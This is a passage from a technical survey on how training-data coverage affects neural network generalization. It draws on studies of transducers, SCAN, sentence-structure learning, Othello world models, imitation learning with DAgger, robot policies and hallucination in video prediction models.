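The right output for "b" depends on the state. If every training string begins with "a", the transition for an initial "b" never occurs, and a network that copies its input makes no mistakes in training. If one string in 1,000 begins with "b", a training set of 16,000 strings contains about 16 examples of that transition.

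In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) tested how many examples are enough. They generated 2,800 transducers with 10 to 100 states, 10 input symbols and 30 output symbols, and picked the next state and output of every transition at random. For each transducer, they collected 20,000 distinct pairs of input and output strings from random walks of up to 50 steps and trained an LSTM on four fifths of the pairs. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory as it goes.

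Most networks learned their transducer either completely or hardly at all. The best predictor of success was the number of training strings that used each transition. Networks generalized well when every transition occurred in at least about 400 strings, and below that they mostly failed. In the few failures with accuracy above zero, the transitions near the start of the strings had enough examples. This all-or-nothing pattern makes sense because one wrong transition puts the network in the wrong state and probably spoils every later output.

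The threshold is hard to separate from the size of the transducer. A transducer with N states has 10N transitions. If a walk could stop in any state, stopping would be one of 11 equally likely options at each step, and walks would average 10 steps. The 16,000 training strings would then use each transition about

16,000 × 10 ÷ 10N = 16,000/N times.

This equals 400 when N is 40, and accuracy started to drop somewhere between 20 and 40 states. "Fewer than 400 examples per transition" and "more than about 40 states" therefore describe nearly the same transducers. Valvoda and colleagues also tried a larger set, of 40,000 pairs, but only for transducers with 29 to 39 states.

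The figure of 400 also depends on the network. With layers of 300 units instead of 200, the network generalized from fewer examples per transition.

### The SCAN exception

SCAN is a dataset that pairs simple commands with actions, such as "walk twice" with WALK WALK. Valvoda and colleagues calculated that a transducer for SCAN needs 7,728 states, 77 times as many as their largest random transducer. It needs at least 7,727 transitions to connect those states. SCAN commands have at most nine words, so 20,000 of them would use the average transition no more than about 23 times. Under the 400-example rule, a network should fail completely, but the networks learned SCAN almost perfectly when the test commands were a random sample.

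Valvoda and colleagues explain that a small grammar generates all of SCAN. A transducer cannot express "twice" as a general instruction, so it needs separate states for "walk twice" and "jump twice", and more states for what came earlier in the command. The grammar has one rule for "twice", and thousands of commands illustrate it. SCAN's coverage is excellent when measured by grammar rules.

A count of examples per transition thus works only if the network has to learn each transition separately. That is true of random transducers, where knowing one transition reveals nothing about the others. It is less true of chess, where a knight moves the same way from every square, or of street maps, where going north then south usually leads back to the same corner. The threshold of 400 is best read as the number of examples one kind of network needs to learn one arbitrary fact.

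### Sampling by state

Uniformly random strings can leave some states almost unvisited. One of the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages over the symbols 0 and 1, consists of strings containing only 1s. Of the roughly 4.2 million possible strings of 22 symbols, only one belongs to it. Researchers usually compensate by adding more valid strings, which balances the labels but not how often each state is visited.

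Marzouk proposed sampling by state instead. The method searches the automaton for a fixed number of prefixes that lead to each state, attaches random endings to them, and labels the resulting strings. It then adjusts the sample so that for any two states, about half of the endings are valid after one and invalid after the other. This adjustment provides the evidence that tells states apart, which a characteristic sample must also contain.

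Marzouk trained several kinds of recurrent network on the Tomita languages, using both uniform and state-based samples, then extracted automata from them. The best extraction method recovered exactly the right automaton in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the network and the language. But the published results do not separate the two kinds of training data, so it is unknown whether sampling by state improved the extracted automata.

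The results give another reason to doubt that the number of states determines how hard a language is to learn. The best method recovered a five-state language more reliably than the language of all ones, which needs only two states. The comparison is confounded, because the five-state language had 1,750 training strings and the all-ones language had 800.

### Filling in missing transitions

Real data nearly always leave out some transitions. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) built transducers for practical tasks such as inflecting verbs, where the input is "run" with tags for the third person singular and the output is "runs". They trained a small recurrent network on the examples, clustered its internal activity, and made each cluster a state of the transducer.

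A network produces some output for any input, but a transducer stops at the first transition it lacks. Ginn and colleagues therefore ran synthetic strings through the trained network and added the transitions these revealed to the transducer. For verb and noun forms, they made the strings by giving words in the training set different grammatical tags. For other tasks, they combined short fragments of training words.

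Leaving out the synthetic strings lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on the three word-form and pronunciation datasets in the comparison. These strings were labeled only with the network's own predictions, and the network never trained on them. Since adding them made the transducers more accurate on real test words, the network's predictions must often have been correct for transitions missing from its training data. As with SCAN, the likely reason is that word forms follow patterns, so one verb provides evidence about others.

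### Longer training strings

A network can be trained on every short string thousands of times and still not learn the rule. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained networks to reverse strings made from two letters. One design, the Stack-RNN, has a stack for memory and can add or remove items only at the top. To reverse a string, it can put each letter on the stack and then take them off in reverse order.

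The Stack-RNN failed on longer strings when all its training strings had fewer than 10 letters. Training on a wider range of lengths sharply improved its accuracy on much longer strings. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the network in effect memorizes a table of answers when the training strings are short.

The number of possible strings supports this. Only 1,022 strings have one to nine letters, so in the study's standard training of a million steps with 128 strings per step, each would appear about 125,000 times on average. More repetition could hardly have helped. About 2.1 million strings have up to 20 letters, and a table of them would take far more capacity to store than the rule.

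The jump was seen in one task and one design, and training on a wide range of lengths was not enough for others. In the main experiments, networks were trained on strings of up to 40 letters and tested on strings of 41 to 500. The best Stack-RNN reversed the test strings perfectly. The best transformer got 62% of letters right, compared with 50% for guessing, and an LSTM did no better. Delétang and colleagues think transformers fail because the signals that mark positions take unfamiliar values in longer strings, much like the position vectors in the chess networks that broke down after half-move 150.

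The training objective also changes how much data a network needs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) compares results for a language in which each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In one earlier study, LSTMs trained on up to 100 a's began accepting invalid strings at 256. Lan and colleagues had previously used an objective that minimizes the combined description length of the network and the data. From 500 strings with at most 22 a's, it produced a network that is correct for any number of a's. In some of the 2023 tests, this objective also gave possibly perfect generalization from much less data, but in others it failed, perhaps because the search did not find the best network.

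### Two rules for forming questions

Human languages raise a similar problem. To turn "the dog will chase the cat that can climb" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front. The correct rule is hierarchical and moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, wherever it appears. A learner could instead infer a linear rule that moves the first auxiliary. That rule also gives the right question here, but it turns "the dog that can bark will sleep" into the ungrammatical "can the dog that bark will sleep?"

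The first sentence is right-branching, because the extra clause comes after the main verb. The second is center-embedded, because the extra clause interrupts the main clause. Only center-embedded sentences distinguish the two rules.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer transformers on artificial English with a vocabulary of 72 words. Every question in the training data fitted both the hierarchical rule and the linear rule. The test questions fitted only the hierarchical rule, so a network that followed it would score 100% and one that followed the linear rule would score 0%. The training data also included a second task, repeating a statement unchanged. These statements could be center-embedded without showing how to form a question from them.

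Every training set had 50,000 questions, and most also had 50,000 statements. Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks on each mixture, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

| Statements in the training data | Result on the test questions |
|---|---|
| None | No network learned the hierarchical rule |
| All center-embedded | Networks strongly favored the hierarchical rule |
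| 99% center-embedded, 1% right-branching | Noticeably fewer networks learned the hierarchical rule |
| 90% center-embedded, 10% right-branching | Stable networks divided between the two rules |
| 1% center-embedded, 99% right-branching | Networks reliably learned the linear rule |
| All right-branching | Networks followed neither rule and scored about 25%, as by guessing |

All the networks answered familiar kinds of questions perfectly, so ordinary test accuracy gave no hint of these differences.

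The center-embedded statements contradict the shortcut of choosing "do" or "does" to match the nearest noun, though they don't contradict the linear rule for questions, because they are not questions. The networks learned to predict every word, including these auxiliaries. In a right-branching sentence, the subject stands just before its verb, so the shortcut works. In "the dogs that the zebra does see do sleep", the noun nearest to the last auxiliary is "zebra", but the auxiliary agrees with "dogs". Qin and colleagues argue that tracking such links is more efficient with a tree-like analysis of the sentence, which the network then also uses for questions.

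Results were similar on a second task, in which networks had to change sentences from the past tense to the present, for example from "the dog near the cat slept" to "the dog near the cat sleeps". The linear shortcut is to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. This always worked in training, because that noun matched the subject in number. Qin and colleagues kept the number of sentences fixed and varied the share that were center-embedded.

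When 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most networks did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences where the two nouns differed, which suggests that they followed the nearest noun. As the share rose to 50%, most networks used the real subject in both types of sentence. Sentences like "the keys that unlock the cabinet are here", where both verbs have the same subject, helped more than sentences like "the keys that the bear uses are here". For questions, the two kinds helped equally.

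The training objective and pretraining also influence whether networks learn hierarchical rules. Qin and colleagues cite work by Ahuja and colleagues (2024) in which networks learned such rules only when trained to model the whole text. They also cite studies in which transformers pretrained on Wikipedia or on speech to children later formed questions hierarchically.

### Variety of sentence structure

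Qin and colleagues also varied the number of sentence structures among the 50,000 center-embedded statements. Two sentences have the same structure if they differ only in their words.

With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable but the networks learned no general rule. A network trained on one structure formed questions correctly from sentences with that structure or a similar one, but guessed when the structure was very different. With 5 to 20 structures, results were unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

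The total number of sentences stayed the same, so more structures meant fewer examples of each. Going from 5 structures to 50 cut the average from 10,000 sentences per structure to 1,000, yet the networks generalized better. Their worse generalization with 5 structures therefore can't have come from seeing too few examples of each.

More variety sometimes favored the wrong rule. Right-branching sentences allow little variation in structure, so Qin and colleagues used the mixture with 1% center-embedded statements and varied the structures within that 1%. The same three stages appeared, but with high variety the networks settled on the linear rule. This also helps explain the odd results in the last two rows of the table. Removing the final 1% of center-embedded statements removed most of the variety, and the networks then did not learn even the linear rule properly.

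### Mixed data and random seeds

Mixtures of the two sentence types made training unstable. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and measured its instability as

total variation = average of |accuracy now − accuracy at the previous test|

A network that swings between 20% and 80% at every test scores 0.6, and one that has settled scores close to 0. Networks with low scores had almost always ended at 0% or 100% on the test questions, meaning they consistently followed one rule. The others kept moving between the two rules long after their training loss had leveled off. On the original dataset, which contains both sentence types, all the networks first learned the linear rule, and some later switched to the hierarchical one.

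When both rules fit every training question, the loss differs little between them. Each type of statement favors a different rule, and when neither type dominates, small random differences in the starting weights and data order can decide which rule the network learns. A researcher who trained only one network on such a mixture could report either rule with equal confidence.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, found that random seeds also divide networks into clusters on other tasks, including addition with longer numbers than in training. In one experiment, the researchers reset part of a language model with half a billion weights in 80 different random ways, then trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions.

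| Share of exam questions | Accuracy of the 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0%, because they did not answer in the required format |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% (the score for guessing) or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

At 10%, a model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format every time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an ability can seem to appear suddenly even when the probability of learning it changes gradually. This may also be true of the 400-example threshold. A network might still occasionally learn a transducer below that threshold, and the larger LSTMs that needed fewer examples would have been more likely to learn one.

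### Frequency, variety or contradiction

For random transducers, the most natural explanation of the threshold is how often each transition appears in the training data. The transitions are arbitrary, so a network that sees too few examples of one transition can't infer it from the others.

Frequency explains much less when the language has structure. The networks learned SCAN with far fewer than 400 examples per transition, while the Stack-RNN failed on string reversal with over 100,000 repetitions of each short string. In string reversal and the experiments with sentence structures, variety mattered because it made memorizing the cases one by one too difficult. Networks in the regression experiments also stopped memorizing tasks once there were enough of them.

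Variety pushes a network towards some general rule, but Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the type of example determines which rule it learns. Examples that steer a network away from the shortcut must be common enough relative to those that favor the shortcut, but they need not contradict it directly, since no training question did. Networks trained on the mixture with 1% center-embedded statements still learned the linear rule, even though they saw 500 of those statements, more than the 400 examples that were enough for a random transition.

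The two numbers come from different networks and tasks, so they are only loosely comparable. A better test would use a single language and separately vary the number of examples per transition, the number of distinct structures, and the share of examples on which the shortcut fails. None of these studies varied all three this way.

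## What is inside networks trained on broad data

Most of the evidence so far concerns what networks output. Whether a network that follows the rules also uses them internally to compute its outputs is a separate question, which researchers have studied most closely in the Othello network trained on 20 million random games.

The Othello network trained on random games almost always plays valid moves, and a probe can read the board from its activations. These are separate results, and neither shows that the network works by a compact algorithm, meaning one with a short description that covers every square, as the rulebook does. Nobody has found such an algorithm in it, although small networks trained on broad data have learned compact methods for simpler tasks, such as the rotation method for modular addition.

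The network makes more illegal moves when its moves are sampled from its predicted probabilities, because sampling sometimes picks a square with a very low probability. Its top prediction is illegal only 0.01% of the time. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, generated 1,000 whole games by sampling, and every move was legal in 885 of them. If errors are independent, that is about one illegal move in 475, or 20 times the error rate of the top prediction.

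The network's activations also reflect many illegal moves after they happen. Cao and colleagues replaced a move in a legal game with an illegal one and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. The probe was right 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although the network's training data contained no illegal moves.

### A board of "mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues needed two-layer probes to read the board because they labelled discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each square as empty, "mine" (a disc of the player about to move) or "yours" (an opponent's disc). After the seventh of the eight layers, linear probes with these labels were right on 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for linear probes for black and white.

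The labels matter because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can't reverse its answer depending on whose turn it is. It can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. On average over a game, about half the squares are occupied, so guessing their colors gives a score of about 75%.

To test whether the network uses this code, Nanda and colleagues changed the color of one disc in each of 1,000 positions. They added the probe's direction for the new label to the activations at every layer, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most likely squares and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 2.72 errors without the added direction and 0.10 with it.

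But the network doesn't always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets all 64 squares right, and this happens more often as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Editing the board code still changes the network's late moves, so these circuits seem to work alongside it.

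The code also reflects the layout of the board. It has 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and a label. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaced these with one set of vectors for squares, another for labels and a way of combining them. The new probe was still 99% accurate with 57.5% as many parameters. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbors on the board, even though the network receives squares only as arbitrary symbols. The paper does not claim that the network itself computes with these parts. Its result shows that the board code can be described compactly, but not that the network updates the board with a compact algorithm.

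### When the board is readable but edits fail

A network may not use the board to choose moves even when a probe can read it from the network's activations. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained networks with one to eight layers on more than 20 million random games. Even a network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves 94.9% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the full network, where they were right on 91% of squares. But editing the board representation in one-layer networks did not change their moves as expected, although it did in a four-layer network.

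The rules of the game matter too. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same eight-layer design on random games of standard Othello and three simpler variants, using 18 million games of each. One variant let players place a disc next to any of their own discs, another removed flipping, and the third did both.

The table shows how well a linear probe read the board and how well two kinds of edit worked. A probe score of 0 means the probe did no better than always guessing the most common content of each square, and 1 means it was perfect. For edits, −1 means the predictions still match the original board, and +1 means they match the edited one. The second kind of edit overwrites the activations at one layer with those that a separate network predicts for the new board.

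| Rules | Linear probe | Edit along the probe's directions | Overwriting the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

In the last variant, every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so each square always gets the same color. A probe can read the whole board even from an untrained network. The trained network never needs to represent color separately from the square, which explains why changing the color has no effect.

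The failure is harder to interpret with adjacent placement and no flips, because the legal moves still depend on the colors. Overwriting worked well, with a score of +0.86, when Brodjian and colleagues fitted the map at a single point in the game. The network may therefore use the colors but encode them differently as the game goes on.

Brodjian and colleagues attribute the differences to the smallest summary of past moves that still allows the best possible predictions. When the rules are complex, few summaries simpler than the board allow such predictions. When a simpler summary is enough, more scale creates no pressure to represent anything else, since the networks already predict almost optimally. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, which fits this explanation.

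### Many local rules

In 2024, a team of researchers traced how the random-game network works out the board. They concluded that it probably combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, though they could not exclude a compact algorithm as well. They traced one of the rules to a single neuron in the second layer, as Singh, Wen and colleagues recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). The rule concerns four squares in a row:

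If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

Suppose the opponent plays on A4 when B4 and C4 hold the player's discs and D4 holds one of the opponent's. The move traps the discs on B4 and C4, so all three squares now belong to the opponent and the rule is right. But the rule does not check that D4 holds an opponent's disc. If D4 holds the player's disc and E4 is empty, the move traps nothing in the row, and A4 must have been legal because of a line in another direction. The rule still shifts B4 and C4 towards the opponent. Other rules then correct the mistake, and the network reaches the right answer a few layers later than usual.

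Other neurons detect patterns that make a move legal. Each pattern is one line of the opponent's discs that the move would trap. A corner has 18 patterns, because the line can run in three directions and contain one to six discs. The whole board has 1,036 patterns.

The 2024 team found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 boards. A neuron scores 1 only if it is active on every board that contains one of its patterns and on no others. In three of the later layers, neurons that each respond to a single move matched 75.2% of all 1,036 patterns this closely. Including other neurons and accepting scores above 0.9 raised the share to 90.6%. However, 76 of the patterns are for the four central squares, which are never empty, so they can't make a move legal. Excluding them raises the shares to about 81% and 98%.

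Some neurons respond mainly to the move number. Corners cannot be legal moves early in the game but often are near the end, so the move number helps predict legal moves even without information about the board. This is a heuristic in the strict sense, because it relies on how random games usually develop and is not part of the rules of Othello.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. They used decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth layer, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons well, with an R² above 0.7.

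They then switched off the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern. For squares outside the central 16, this lowered the probability of the move by 6.2 percentage points when that pattern made the move legal, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern did. The probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases in the first group and 0.8% in the second. The neurons evidently do what the trees describe, but the network can usually still predict the move without them.

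More than half of the neurons in the sixth layer do not fit a short tree, which limits how much single neurons can explain. Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms also contribute to the predictions. They cite a later post by Maar (2025) describing circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later moves. These circuits span the board, so a list of local rules would miss them.

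### Whether a list of checks is an algorithm

One reply to the 2024 analysis is that any fast parallel computation looks like a collection of local checks. A programmer can write a test for legal moves as a few nested loops over squares and directions, but the processor runs it as a long series of small checks, and only their order reveals the loops. A network that performs the checks simultaneously has no such order, so even a perfect implementation of the rule could look like a bag of heuristics.

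A better test is whether a short description generates all the checks. The 1,036 patterns pass because a single sentence defines them, so a complete set of exact detectors would be the rule for legal moves, written out square by square. The A4 rule is different because it gives wrong answers on some boards, which other rules have to correct. Nobody seems to have found a short description that generates both the rough rules and their corrections.

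This network cannot use the most obvious algorithm for tracking the board, which is to update it after every move, up to 60 times in sequence. The network has only eight layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers computed, for both the current move and previous ones. If the sixth layer completes the board after move 20, only the seventh and eighth layers can use that board when processing move 21. The network can therefore make at most eight updates in sequence. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this as a general limit on how transformers track state.

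A network can partly get around the limit if it can combine several updates into one. If it merged them in pairs, as in path merging in graph search, it could cover 60 moves in six rounds. But the discs that an Othello move flips depend on the board before it, so these updates are probably hard to combine. An eight-layer transformer may not be able to do much better than rules that ignore the previous board and are usually right.

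*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied tracking objects through a series of rearrangements, a task whose updates can be combined. Some transformers learned to merge the rearrangements. Others first used a shortcut, ruling out some of the possible final orders by parity (whether the total number of swaps is odd or even). Training on an intermediate task could steer networks towards either method, so the final task alone did not determine which one they learned.

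A compact mechanism can also explain part of a task. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found a sparse circuit in a transformer trained on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. The circuit accounts for the most common kind of forced placement. The network's activations also represent groups of cells that share a constraint, as well as single cells.

A network trained on varied data can predict accurately without learning a compact law. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits from many randomly generated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately in systems it had not seen. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data.

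### One network, two sets of rules

Another way to broaden the data is to mix games with different rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained eight-layer networks on 20 million random games of one variant or on 20 million from each of two. The variants were standard Othello and three others:

- NoMidFlip flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line.
- DelFlank removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and lets players place a disc next to any of their own.
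- Iago has the standard rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

All the networks predicted almost as well as possible. Chawla and colleagues then measured the similarity between the directions that linear probes found for each variant's board in the mixed networks, where 1 means the directions are identical. They also measured the similarity after rotating one set of directions to fit the other as closely as possible. Random directions reach 0.68 after this rotation.

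| Variant mixed with standard Othello | Similarity | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | slightly higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |

For NoMidFlip and DelFlank, editing the networks' board representation with the other variant's probe worked nearly as well as editing it with the matching probe. The networks therefore used one board representation for both variants. This is efficient, but it does not show that the networks update the board with a compact algorithm.

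The same moves can produce different boards in standard Othello and NoMidFlip, so a network also has to identify the variant. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers that does this. They tested it on openings that fitted both variants, measuring the probability the network assigned to moves legal in only one variant. Without intervention, the moves legal only in standard Othello received 48% of this probability. Steering the circuit in one direction raised their share to 68%, and steering it in the other lowered it to 1%.

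Disabling the circuit barely affected ordinary accuracy, as the total probability of legal moves fell from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability of moves legal only in the wrong variant rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. An average over all moves would hardly reveal that the network could no longer distinguish the variants.

The Othello variant DelFlank shows how coverage affects which boards a network tracks. Some long move sequences are legal in both DelFlank and standard Othello, but random DelFlank games almost never produce them. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to be legal in both after five moves, 19 after ten, and at most one after more than 12. On longer shared sequences, probes recovered the standard board from the network with about 99% accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network in effect treated these sequences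 as standard Othello, which gives the best predictions because nearly all such sequences in its training data come from standard games.

Steering the second layer towards DelFlank raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board from 67% to 77%, so the network retained some ability to track it. Chawla and colleagues tested only one network design, trained on equal mixtures of two variants. Less balanced mixtures might more often produce networks that track the rarer variant's board poorly.

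### Size, depth and longer training

Models trained on random games make valid moves only when there are many of those games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on different numbers of championship and random games. They included the comparison gjm had wanted, between equally small sets of both. The table gives the range of error rates for the models not pretrained on text, each tested on the type of game it was trained on.

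| Training games | Illegal top predictions, championship | Illegal top predictions, random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21% to 50% | 36% to 74% |
| 20,000 | 5% to 18% | 24% to 38% |
| About 120,000 (all championship games) | 4% to 6% | not tested |
| 200,000 | not available | 14% to 21% |
| 2 million | not available | 8% to 16% |
| All random games | not available | less than 0.1% |

With 20,000 games, every model did better when trained on championship games than on random ones. Training on 200,000 random games still gave higher error rates than training on about 120,000 championship games. The random-game network's near-perfect legality therefore depended heavily on the size of its training set. The comparison gives championship games an advantage, because strong players' moves are more predictable and the test games were of the same kind. It also doesn't include forced detours, where the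 championship network failed most clearly.

Larger networks perform better when trained on the same data. With 20,000 games, the larger versions of each model made fewer errors, and the improvement was greater on random games. In Hazineh and colleagues' experiments, the share of legal predictions rose from 94.9% in the smallest network to 99.9% in the best one. Neither study tested whether larger networks use fewer rules or more general ones.

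Researchers have studied longer training less. Chawla and colleagues trained their single-variant networks for 250 passes through 20 million games, but training had converged well before the end. No one seems to have tested whether much longer training would replace the Othello network's local rules with a compact algorithm, as it replaced memorized answers in modular addition.

Changing the architecture can have a much larger effect than adding layers. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) compares an ordinary eight-layer transformer with networks that divide eight layers between a parallel part and a recurrent part. The recurrent part receives its own final output from the previous item, so it can update a state at each item, however long the sequence. On a task that tracks five objects through a series of swaps, the recurrent design got 97% of final arrangements right at eight times the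 training length, while the ordinary transformer got less than 1%. When the recurrent network passed its output forward only every fourth item, accuracy on sequences of 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%.

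## Behavior on unfamiliar inputs in robots, agents and large language models

A program can list every junction in a street map and generate as many random Othello games as a researcher wants. But a robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions, and every recorded attempt takes time and may break something. Nobody can list the states a conversation with a language model might reach. The training data for robots and language models usually come from experts, or from whatever people happened to record. Controlled comparisons are therefore rarer for these systems, and they often measure coverage only indirectly.

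### How small errors compound

In imitation learning, a policy (the program's way of choosing actions) trains on states that the expert reached, but in use its own actions determine which states come next. Once it drifts off the expert's path, it reaches states that the training data did not cover, as the taxi network trained on shortest routes does after a forced turn.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had already proved. Suppose an episode lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, with 1 the worst. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, averaged over all steps. The argument then runs as follows:

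1. Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert does, so it adds no cost.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step.
3. After the mistake, the learner may never find its way back. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T of them.
4. The error rates for the separate steps add up to Tε, so the expected extra cost is at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

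With an error rate averaging 1% over 50 steps, the learner can lose at most 50² × 0.01 = 25 steps on average, or half the episode. It reaches this limit only if all the errors fall on the first step, which gives it a 50% chance of losing all 50 steps. If it instead has a 1% chance of error at every step and never recovers, it loses about 11 steps on average. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would lose only half a step.

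The same thing can happen to sequence models, because next-token training always supplies the correct earlier items. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula for the number of mistakes. If a predictor errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, the formula gives about 9 mistakes in 50 items when it has to rely on its own output.

More expert data can lower ε, but the factor of T² remains.

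### Labeling the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which changes where the training states come from:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recorded episodes.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat.

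The data then include the learner's typical mistakes and show how the expert recovers from them. The limit on the extra cost becomes uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate on states that the learners themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

| Training | Limit on extra cost over 50 steps at 1% error |
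|---|---|
| Expert's recordings only | 25 |
| DAgger, a mistake costs one step (u = 1) | 0.5 |
| DAgger, a mistake costs five steps (u = 5) | 2.5 |
| DAgger, a mistake ruins the episode (u = 50) | 25 |

The DAgger rows leave out a constant that grows with the difficulty of recovering from a mistake. DAgger therefore helps when recovery is possible but gives no better guarantee when one mistake is fatal. The comparison also slightly favors DAgger, since keeping the error rate at 1% may be harder when a policy has to handle a wider range of states. In practice, DAgger outperformed earlier imitation methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

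### Robots that practice more variedly

Robots can also learn from their own attempts without an expert's labels. In its robot experiment, *Beyond Validation Loss* added 1,000 attempts by an earlier or a later version of one policy to 200 expert demonstrations. The training data included the failed attempts because they also show what an action leads to.

The study measures a policy's coverage by how often at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Suppose one policy succeeds half of the time from each of two starting positions, while another always succeeds from one and never from the other. Both succeed in 50% of single attempts, but with ten attempts from each position, the first almost certainly succeeds at least once from both, while the second still succeeds from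 only one. As training continued, the robot policies became more like the second policy.

The higher-coverage attempts improved predictions only slightly. The error in predictions two steps ahead was 2.5% lower on a threading task and 1.2% lower on a task of putting away a mug. The shared demonstrations may have limited the difference.

The effect on the robots' own success was larger. The researchers collected equal numbers of attempts from both versions, kept only the successes, and trained new policies on them together with the original demonstrations. The new policies succeeded in 37.1% of threading attempts when trained on the more varied data and 32.1% when trained on the less varied data. For the mug task, the figures were 55.8% and 50.2%.

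A test on a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block gave a similar result. Adding 200 attempts by the higher-coverage policy produced sharper and more accurate video predictions than adding 200 by the later policy. However, the higher-coverage policy also succeeded more often on single attempts at this task, so the benefit may not come from variety alone.

All these comparisons measure coverage by success. A policy that succeeds from more starting positions probably visits more kinds of states, but the study didn't count how many each policy visited.

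### Where a video model goes wrong

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied coverage more directly. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, such as walking, moving objects and arcade games. They trained a network with 350 million weights on 200 of the tasks to predict the next frames from earlier frames and a chosen action.

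They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, and they describe three kinds:

- Perceptual hallucination starts with the current picture. The network might redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data.
- Action-marginalized hallucination means that the prediction hardly depends on the chosen action.
- Scene-diverging hallucination develops over several steps and ends in an impossible event, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

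Hansen and Wang tested three warning signs of prediction error that need no labels. The first is how much a predicted frame changes when the network decodes it into a picture and encodes it again. The second is how much the prediction still shifts late in generation. The third is how much predictions differ when only the random noise changes. Across 9,000 unfamiliar sequences, each sign correlated with the actual prediction error at about 0.80 in absolute value, after adjustment for the amount of movement in a scene.

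In the four tasks Hansen and Wang mapped, the warning signs were strongest in rarely visited states. This alone doesn't prove that poor coverage causes hallucination, because rare states may also be harder to predict. A sampling experiment gives better evidence. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the data, and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training with every task equally likely to be sampled, which raised the share of the smallest 20 to about 10% without adding new video.

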